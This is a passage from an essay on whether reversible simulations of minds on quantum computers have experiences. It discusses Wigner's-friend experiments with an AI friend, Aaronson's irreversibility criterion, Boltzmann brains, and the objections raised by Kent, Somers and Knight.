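−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2

To see why, take all the runs in which Quall-E thought "+1", including those that Alice went on to reverse. In these runs A₁ is +1 whenever she reads the message, so the first two terms are −⟨B₁⟩ + ⟨B₂⟩. By Local Agency, Alice's choice makes no difference to Bob's averages, so they are the same in the runs she reverses, and the whole expression becomes

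−⟨B₁(1 + A₂)⟩ + ⟨B₂(1 − A₂)⟩

Bob's results are always +1 or −1, so the first term is at most 1 + ⟨A₂⟩ and the second at most 1 − ⟨A₂⟩. Local Agency also means that ⟨A₂⟩ does not depend on Bob's choice, so the total is at most 2. The runs in which Quall-E thought "−1" give the same limit, and the proportion of each kind of run cannot depend on what Alice or Bob chose. But quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, about 2.83.

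The proof requires that Quall-E had a definite thought even in the runs that Alice reversed. This is very close to the functionalist's claim that reversing a simulation does not cancel its thoughts, though Wiseman and colleagues treat it as a plausible assumption and remain neutral on which of the proof's six is false. They also note that Quall-E might object to losing a second of its life, or worry that the reversal would be unpleasant or would destroy the Quall-E who made the observation and create a new one. Given this uncertainty, they would require its consent and perhaps let it withdraw from any run.

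The hardware is a long way off. Wiseman and colleagues assume that the program needs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, a common estimate for a human brain, and convert these into 10¹⁹ elementary logic gates. With a workspace bit for each gate and an allowance for moving data, one second of thought requires about 3 × 10¹⁹ error-corrected qubits and 10¹⁴ successive steps. At 189 microseconds a step, Quall-E would take almost 600 years to complete one second of human thought.

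They describe these figures as a rough upper bound. Better error correction and faster gates might give a speedup of 10⁴ to 10⁶, and exploiting the structure of the AI program might give a further factor of 10³ to 10⁴. At best, these gains together would bring Quall-E up to human speed. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, says that the necessary computer and AI appear feasible in the coming decades.

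### Which assumption would Aaronson reject?

By Aaronson's criterion, Quall-E is not conscious during the experiment, because its thoughts leave no irreversible traces. The criterion also implies that it was not conscious during the earlier conversations in which it showed its intelligence. Although the computer cleared its workspace irreversibly at that stage, Quall-E fails the criterion because it is an ordinary digital program that anyone could copy.

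This does not conflict with any of the six assumptions as stated. Wiseman and colleagues define thought by cognitive ability and deliberately avoid equating thoughts with conscious thoughts or sensations. Aaronson grants that an unconscious emulation could talk about consciousness as well as the original person, so he could also grant that Quall-E has thoughts in their sense. But he expects large quantum computers to be possible, and if human-level AI is possible too, he must reject one of the four assumptions about minds and causes. His criterion gives him a reason to reject Friendliness, because he can say that Quall-E has thoughts but that only conscious thoughts are real in the way his own are. The criterion does not imply that last claim, so he would have to assume it separately.

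Supporters of spontaneous collapse reject Friendliness on related grounds. In their theories, random collapses soon leave a human brain in one definite state. But a quantum computer corrects the collapses like any other error, so nothing in the computer's state corresponds to one thought rather than the other.

### Kent's objections

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2023) says he thinks the theorem needs stronger assumptions, because the number of friends might change during the experiment. There might be one Quall-E at the start, two after the observation (one who saw 0 and one who saw 1), and one again after Alice reads the message or reverses the computer. Each could truthfully say that its thoughts were absolutely real. But the proof begins by selecting the runs in which Quall-E thought "+1", and in this case every run contains one Quall-E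 who thought "+1" and another who thought "−1". Alice's result then has no single thought to match, so the limit of 2 no longer follows.

Kent's argument applies even in some theories with only one world. In these theories, matter is spread across space with a certain density, and the friend could briefly exist as two overlapping copies, each with half the usual density. Kent thinks both might be conscious, since consciousness probably does not depend on density. To rule this out, he proposes the further assumption that a conscious observer has at most one conscious successor at any later time and at most one conscious predecessor at any earlier time. This repairs the proof, but fewer people would accept it than would accept the original assumptions. Kent's picture would mean that the reversed simulation in Aaronson's puzzle was conscious, and that if it ran on a superposition, several subjects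 may have later become one.

Kent also doubts that the theorem can do without consciousness. Wiseman and colleagues support Ego Absolutism with Descartes' argument that I can be more certain of my own thoughts than of anything else. Kent replies that this works only for conscious thoughts. People with blindsight, for instance, can respond to things they are not aware of seeing, so they communicate unconscious perceptions. Descartes' argument gives them no reason to regard those perceptions as absolutely real. A machine might match a human's abilities while all its thoughts were unconscious, and then Friendliness would fail.

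Kent therefore suggests a conscious version of Friendliness, which says that if a system persuasively displays both human-level ability and honesty, it has conscious thoughts, and those it reports are as real as mine. Aaronson's criterion directly contradicts this claim. Kent does not endorse it either, because a good mathematical theory of consciousness might imply that a friend in a superposition is unconscious, or conscious in only one branch. He seems right that the original wording avoids the question of consciousness but thereby loses its best supporting argument.

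A less prominent point in Kent's paper is more relevant to Aaronson's view. The evidence that mental states depend on brain states is equally consistent with mental states depending on the electromagnetic and gravitational disturbances that brain activity sends out, perhaps to infinity. If they depended on those disturbances, an isolated and reversible Quall-E would lack what conscious thought depends on, much as Aaronson suggests. Physical Supervenience would then be the assumption to reject, because the disturbances need not stay within a bounded region.

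### How far the experiments have come

In the photon experiment by Bong and colleagues, the "friend" was the path of a single photon. They acknowledged how little this resembles an observer, and said that a violation shows either that their assumptions are false or that such friends are not observers. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, moved the test to quantum computers and used larger friends. *Building a human-like observer using deep learning in an extended Wigner's friend experiment* (2024) put a deep-learning system in the friend's role, but only in a simulation.

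In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) programmed several very simple agents on an IBM quantum computer, so that the friend does more than observe. A Reflex Agent records a bit and switches another qubit on or off accordingly. A Guessing Agent uses one measurement to predict the next. The most elaborate, the Betting Agent, has two memory qubits and a two-qubit "wallet". It measures its qubit, stakes 1/4 or 3/4 on the outcome of a second measurement depending on the first result, and collects any winnings. When Alice chooses to reverse, the circuit undoes the payout, the bet and both memories.

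Over ten series of 10,000 runs, the measured value exceeded the limit of 2 by 0.465 for the Reflex Agent, 0.435 for the Guessing Agent and 0.306 for the Betting Agent, out of a possible 0.828. Hardware noise can explain the decline, since the more elaborate agents need more gates, but the data do not rule out a further effect of complexity. The test also has serious loopholes. Alice's and Bob's qubits sat on the same chip, but for the longest circuit they should have been about 1.8 kilometres apart. The same processor also generated their random choices. Laux and Cavalcanti say that their agents do not satisfy the assumptions about thought, and that quantum computers lag far behind AI.

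Even a perfect experiment with Quall-E as the friend would not show that it felt anything. The inequality contains only Alice's and Bob's results, and the reversed runs leave no record of Quall-E's thought to compare them with. Quantum mechanics predicts the same maximum for a photon, a betting circuit and a human-level AI, and in Laux and Cavalcanti's noise-free simulations, all the agents reached it. A functionalist and Aaronson would both expect Quall-E to violate the inequality. The functionalist could then give up Ego Absolutism or Local Agency, and Aaronson could give up Friendliness.

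We would learn more from the opposite result. If simple circuits kept violating the inequality but Quall-E never did, and the hardware was good enough to rule out noise, this would suggest that thinking interferes with quantum superposition, as Wigner once suspected. Both the functionalist and Aaronson would then be wrong to suppose that anyone could run a thinking brain on a quantum computer and reverse it.

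## Can a later reversal decide whether there was an experience?

Whether a reversed simulation had experiences could affect what you ought to believe about yourself, even if no test on the machine could settle it. Davenport and Olum showed this with a bet. They put a brain simulation in one path of a double-slit experiment. An electron that goes through the upper slit starts a reversible computer, which simulates a person thinking, runs back to its initial state and releases the electron exactly as it arrived. The lower path leads directly to the screen, with a delay so that both routes take equally long. The screen then shows an interference pattern, which guarantees that the computer left no trace of having run.

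Did it run? Normally this question has no more meaning than asking which slit the electron went through. But suppose there are 1,000 of these boxes, plus 10 ordinary computers that simulate human thought and never go into reverse. While you sleep tonight, someone copies the state of your brain into all 1,010 machines and destroys your body. When you wake up, how likely is it that you are in one of the boxes? The answer depends on the reference class, the set of observers among whom you should reason as if you might be any member:

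- If every reversed simulation counts, the odds are 1,000 to 10, or 100 to 1, that you are in a box.
- If each counts half, because the computation had a 50% chance of having taken place, the odds are 50 to 1.
- If none of them counts, you can be certain that you are in an ordinary computer.

The bet shows that the question has consequences, but nobody could use it to find the answer. Only the people in the ordinary computers can keep their winnings, so betting on "ordinary" never leads to a lasting loss, even if 1,000 people lost the bet before the reversal removed every trace of them.

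### Brains in empty space

Davenport and Olum were interested in reversed computers because of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance fluctuations, with false memories, and usually last just long enough for a thought or two. In a universe that lasts forever, they could vastly outnumber brains that evolved, in which case you should expect to be one. But a Boltzmann brain would have no reason to trust the physics that led it to this conclusion.

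The kind that most resembles a reversed computer is a fluctuation of the vacuum. The vacuum as a whole is a single unchanging state, but it is also a superposition of everything that a given region could contain, each possibility paired with a matching state of the surroundings:

|vacuum⟩ = Σ a_α |α⟩_inside |α⟩_outside

One of these terms contains a brain with all your present thoughts. If |a_α|² is the probability of such a brain, it is roughly exp(−10⁵⁰) for a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, which is still enough for infinitely many of them in an infinite spacetime. Like the computer in the box, a vacuum brain has to leave everything as it was. It can never send out a lasting signal, because that would change the vacuum as a whole.

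Davenport and Olum left open whether vacuum brains belong in the reference class, finding neither choice entirely satisfactory. A vacuum brain's thoughts can never affect anything, which seems a good reason to exclude it. But the thoughts of a person in a perfectly sealed box could not affect anything outside it either, and it would be strange if you stopped counting as an observer because someone had sealed you in without your knowledge. Excluding vacuum brains would also mean denying Descartes' argument, since a vacuum brain could also think "I think, therefore I am".

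Aaronson suggests that requiring irreversible decoherence for consciousness would solve the Boltzmann brain problem, because such brains would not be conscious. This works for vacuum brains. But in an expanding universe, brains can also form as lasting objects, though far more rarely, with a probability of about exp(−10⁶⁹). According to Davenport and Olum, these can send signals outward forever and so decohere in the usual way. To exclude them, Aaronson needs a further requirement, such as the one in his 2013 essay that a conscious being amplify details left over from the very early universe.

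### Thoughts that become real later

Suppose a measuring device finds a brain in the vacuum and supplies the energy to keep it in existence. The brain then decoheres, but it may already have had many thoughts. If thoughts are real only when they decohere, the measurement made those thoughts real after the fact. The same would happen if someone stopped a double-slit computer at the halfway point and opened the box. Davenport and Olum call this unpalatable, but add that it may be no worse than the accepted idea that only a later measurement can establish the reality of an electron's spin in some direction.

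The comparison is weaker than it looks, because on the usual account, finding that an electron's spin points up does not mean that it pointed up an hour earlier. By analogy, opening the box would produce a person who remembers having had thoughts, but it would not follow that those thoughts had occurred before the box was opened.

A comment by Luke Somers under Aaronson's talk makes the problem of timing harder to avoid. In his thought experiment, a quantum computer simulates Alice inside a much larger sealed Room. As she thinks, Alice takes blank bits from the Room, all set to 0, and returns bits that may be 0 or 1, so she constantly adds entropy, or disorder, to the Room. After a while, the operator tosses a quantum coin. On one result, the Room's entropy escapes into outer space and nobody can undo what Alice did. On the other, the operator reverses Alice and the Room to their initial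 state.

Until the toss, there is only one Alice and one sequence of events, so Somers concludes that it makes no sense to call her conscious in one case and not in the other. He thinks she was conscious in both, because consciousness requires only one thing of the arrow of time, a nearby place to put entropy. When the Room fills up with 1s, Alice's own waste heat kills her, and her consciousness ends only then.

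This also gives an answer to the original puzzle. The blank workspace in a reversible computation does the same job as the Room, so the simulated brain would be conscious while U runs and fills the workspace. The workspace empties while U⁻¹ runs, and Somers suggests that this reversal is something the operator does to the simulation, not part of a conscious process. Functionalists have good reason to give the same answers, though they care about causal roles rather than entropy.

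An ordinary digital Alice would fail Aaronson's criterion even if no one reversed the simulation, because someone could copy her. Using qubits in an unknown state would prevent copying, but the simulation could still be reversed, so the problem of timing would remain.

Another commenter, wolfgang, had already asked about a quantum computer that sends enough photons down a channel to count as conscious by Aaronson's criterion. Depending on a radioactive decay, a mirror at the end of the channel either sends the photons back, which keeps the whole process reversible, or lets them escape forever. wolfgang asked whether the computer is conscious in half of the cases, in all of them, or in a superposition of conscious and unconscious, and guessed that Aaronson would say half. Aaronson called it a superb question. He was inclined to say that the computer was probably not conscious in either case,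 because someone could have restored reversibility.

By the same reasoning, Alice was not conscious whichever way the coin landed, so Aaronson can agree with Somers that the answer must be the same in both cases.

### "Will not" or "could not"

Aaronson's reply to wolfgang is hard to reconcile with his talk, where he accepts that one might have to look billions of years into the future to see whether a system's decoherence was really irreversible. That suggests that a process is irreversible if nobody ever *will* reverse it, whereas the reply requires that nobody *could*.

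On the "will not" reading, Alice's past experience depends on the coin. Aaronson points out that this does not put backward causation into physics, since consciousness plays no part in the fundamental laws. He is right that there is no contradiction, since some facts about the past do depend on later events. For example, whether a wound on Monday was fatal can depend on what happens on Friday. But whether someone was in pain on Monday does not seem to depend on later events. If it did, an operator could torture a simulation today and decide tomorrow whether it had felt pain.

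A commenter in an online discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, imagined an immortal cat that grows up in a sealed box and has a switch to open it. On the "will not" reading, the cat could make its whole past life conscious by pressing the switch.

The "could not" reading avoids this result, but it must specify what counts as possible, and for whom. Suppose someone has built perfect mirrors a light-year away in every direction that would return everything your brain gives off. If what could happen depends on your actual surroundings, then whether you feel anything now depends on mirrors that the light leaving you now won't reach for a year. If anything physics allows counts as possible, you would be unconscious merely because such mirrors could exist.

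Aaronson accepts that if aliens could enclose the Earth in a perfectly reflecting boundary without damaging anyone's brain, his view would imply that humans were never conscious, even if the aliens never came. Since we are conscious, he says, the view would then be wrong. He expects that any real mirrors would disintegrate or leak long before the contents returned to an earlier state, and he invited readers to check this with a calculation. The "could not" reading therefore depends on the claim that, even at the limits of physically possible engineering, someone could isolate and reverse a thinking quantum computer but never a living brain.

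Small leaks are a problem for both readings. Suppose that just before the reversal, a single photon escapes with a perfect record of whether the simulated person has decided on "yes" or "no". If the decision was definite, the operator can still return the machine exactly to its initial state. If the machine was in a superposition, with probabilities p for "yes" and q for "no", applying U⁻¹ to the "yes" branch gives the initial state with amplitude p, and the "no" branch gives it with amplitude q. Without the photon these amplitudes add up to 1, and the reversal always works. The photon stops the branches from interfering, so the probabilities add instead, and the chance of success is

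p² + q²

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the chance is ½. If 100 photons each carry off an independent record of this kind, it falls to about 10⁻³⁰. The chance halves with each photon but never reaches zero, so there is no obvious point at which reversal becomes impossible and consciousness could begin.

A simulation could release a lot of information, but very little about the experience. In the same online discussion, one commenter proposed simulating a mathematician, recording the finished proof and reversing everything else. Another objected that saving any output makes the process irreversible. Bennett's method reverses the work but keeps a copy of the proof. A long proof contains much more than one photon's worth of information, but it doesn't show whether the mathematician was bored or excited. If an experience is real only when it leaves a trace, it is hard to see how the proof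 could make the boredom or excitement real.

### Is anything irreversible in principle?

The "could not" reading also requires decoherence that nobody could undo, and standard quantum mechanics does not seem to include any. In quantum erasure experiments, physicists have reversed decoherence caused by a microscopic environment, which Zeh calls "virtual" decoherence. He calls the kind that makes large objects look classical "real" decoherence, and it is unavoidable and irreversible only in practice. A genuine collapse, in which all but one alternative disappears, would be irreversible by physical law, but Zeh knew of no evidence showing where the Schrödinger equation would have to fail for this to happen.

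A commenter called francis pressed this point under Aaronson's post. Physicists derive irreversible decoherence from idealised assumptions, for example that the environment has a short memory. Experimenters who gain more control over the environment can recover the lost coherence. francis also objected that decoherence depends on how one divides the world into a system and its environment, which quantum mechanics does not specify. Aaronson replied that the division is not completely arbitrary, because physical interactions are local in space. francis answered that one must pick out the subsystems before asking where they are.

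Somers also has to decide how to divide the world, because if the Room counts as part of Alice, no entropy leaves her. But he has a better answer than Aaronson does. Alice dies without a supply of blank bits, which gives him a reason to draw the line where he does.

Aaronson agreed completely with francis about irreversibility, which is why he turned to cosmology. During the talk, someone had raised the case of a solar system enclosed in anti-de Sitter space, which acts like a box with reflecting walls. Everything inside would eventually return close to an earlier state, over and over, so no decoherence there would be irreversible. Our universe, however, seems to be approaching de Sitter space, in which expansion keeps accelerating. Nobody can overtake a photon that has left the Earth, but a distant mirror could send it back. Once the photon has crossed the de Sitter horizon, nothing can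 send it back, because no signal from beyond the horizon can reach us. Aaronson speculates that this makes decoherence irreversible.

Aaronson says that if cosmologists discovered that the cosmological constant, which is positive in de Sitter space, was negative or would become so, it would be stupid to conclude that none of us had ever been conscious. The right conclusion would be that his proposal had failed. This is fair, and it means the proposal could be shown to be wrong. Davenport and Olum consider a less dramatic possibility, in which the dark energy that drives the universe's accelerating expansion eventually decays, leaving ordinary empty space without the horizon that de Sitter space has. The photons would probably still never return, but they could in principle. Decoherence would then be irreversible if that means the photons will not return, but reversible if it means they could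 not.

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubted Aaronson's appeal to cosmology. He first thought Aaronson was proposing that quantum mechanics breaks down. Aaronson denied this, saying that the laws stay the same but the part of the universe we can interact with is an open system. Kalai then objected that cosmological models are speculative, and that principles governing open systems might constrain cosmology instead of following from it. He also thought that irreversible decoherence might make quantum computers impossible. If so, nobody could build the machine in the puzzle, but we still wouldn't know whether reversing a simulated thought would mean that nobody had experienced it.

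### Conscious for whom?

After the talk, several listeners told Aaronson that they would accept his view if he made it relative, so that there are no absolute facts about who is conscious, only facts about who should regard whom as conscious. For example, if aliens were running our whole universe as a simulation and could copy, predict and rewind us, they would not have to regard us as conscious, but we should still regard each other as conscious. Aaronson said he was totally fine with this version.

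In the original puzzle, this means the operator need not regard the simulated person as conscious, but two people in the same simulation should regard each other as conscious. This is a problem because the operator is the one who can hurt the simulated people.

Aaronson also gives up much of the relative version when he considers contact with the aliens. He thinks that if they proved they could copy, predict and rewind us, we should agree with them that we are automata. When a commenter, David C, asked whether human ethics, as well as the aliens', should then have no concern for him, Aaronson answered yes. David C replied that he could not imagine concluding that he was not conscious.

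Shmi Nux, another commenter, objected that Aaronson was too ready to deny that humans are conscious, since humans are the clearest case of consciousness we have. Aaronson replied that we are clearly conscious, but that it is far from clear we still would be if aliens could copy, predict and rewind us.

Shmi Nux answered that Aaronson would surely still consider himself conscious if he knew that someone could press a rewind button. Nux also imagined an alien couple who lose the encryption key to a universe full of humans. If being reversible rules out consciousness, the humans are not conscious while the aliens have the key, because the aliens can still run the universe in reverse. When one of the aliens steps on the key and breaks it, billions of people become conscious without anything changing in their world. The aliens might also be living in a simulation that somebody else can reverse,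 and so on without end.

Aaronson could say that consciousness depends on what physics allows, not on who has the key. But then it would no longer be relative to anyone's abilities, and he would be back to the "could not" reading.

### Knight's argument from relativity

In *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, Andrew Knight (2020) tries to show, without assuming anything about decoherence, that nobody can reverse a conscious state. Knight starts from two premises. The first, supervenience, is that a certain physical state is enough to produce a particular person's conscious state, and that any conscious states that develop from it belong to the same person. The second, copiability, is that someone could create that physical state again elsewhere in space or time without stopping other copies from developing.

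Suppose someone copies a woman's state to two places so far apart that no signal can pass between them in time. Random quantum events then make the copies develop differently. What does she experience? Knight considers three answers:

- She cannot experience neither, because each copy would have been enough on its own.
- She cannot experience both, because what she felt in one place would then depend on events in the other.
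- She cannot experience only one, because nothing could select it without a signal between them.

Knight concludes that Copiability is false. He argues similarly about copies made at different times, saying that the earlier copy's experience would have to depend on what later happened to the other. Since he treats resetting a conscious state as much like copying it at a later time, he concludes that consciousness can arise only once reversal is no longer possible. On this view, if someone could carry out the Wigner's friend experiment, the friend would not be conscious.

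The weak point is the argument against "both". Relativity rules out a single experience that combines events in the two places, but the woman could still have two separate streams of experience, each depending only on events in its own place. Knight excludes this by assuming that a person's identity cannot split. He dismisses philosophers' examples of splitting because they assume that copying is possible. But he assumes this too, to derive a contradiction, so he has to allow for its consequences. He also argues that science requires the person who starts an experiment to be the one who checks the result. But if the experimenter split in two, each successor could remember the preparations and check the result.

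For copies at different times, Knight also assumes that if two experiences feel exactly alike, including the feeling that they are happening now, the person must experience them as simultaneous. This does not follow, just as a clock showing noon on both Monday and Tuesday does not make the two noons simultaneous.

Even if the argument worked, it might not apply to Aaronson's puzzle. Knight allows an exception when something prevents the copies from developing differently, and an exact reversal takes the machine back through the same states without any randomness. Knight could answer that the copies do develop differently, because during the reversal each state leads to an earlier one instead of a later one. But this difference would cause a conflict only if someone experiences the backward run, and functionalists have good reason to deny that anyone does.
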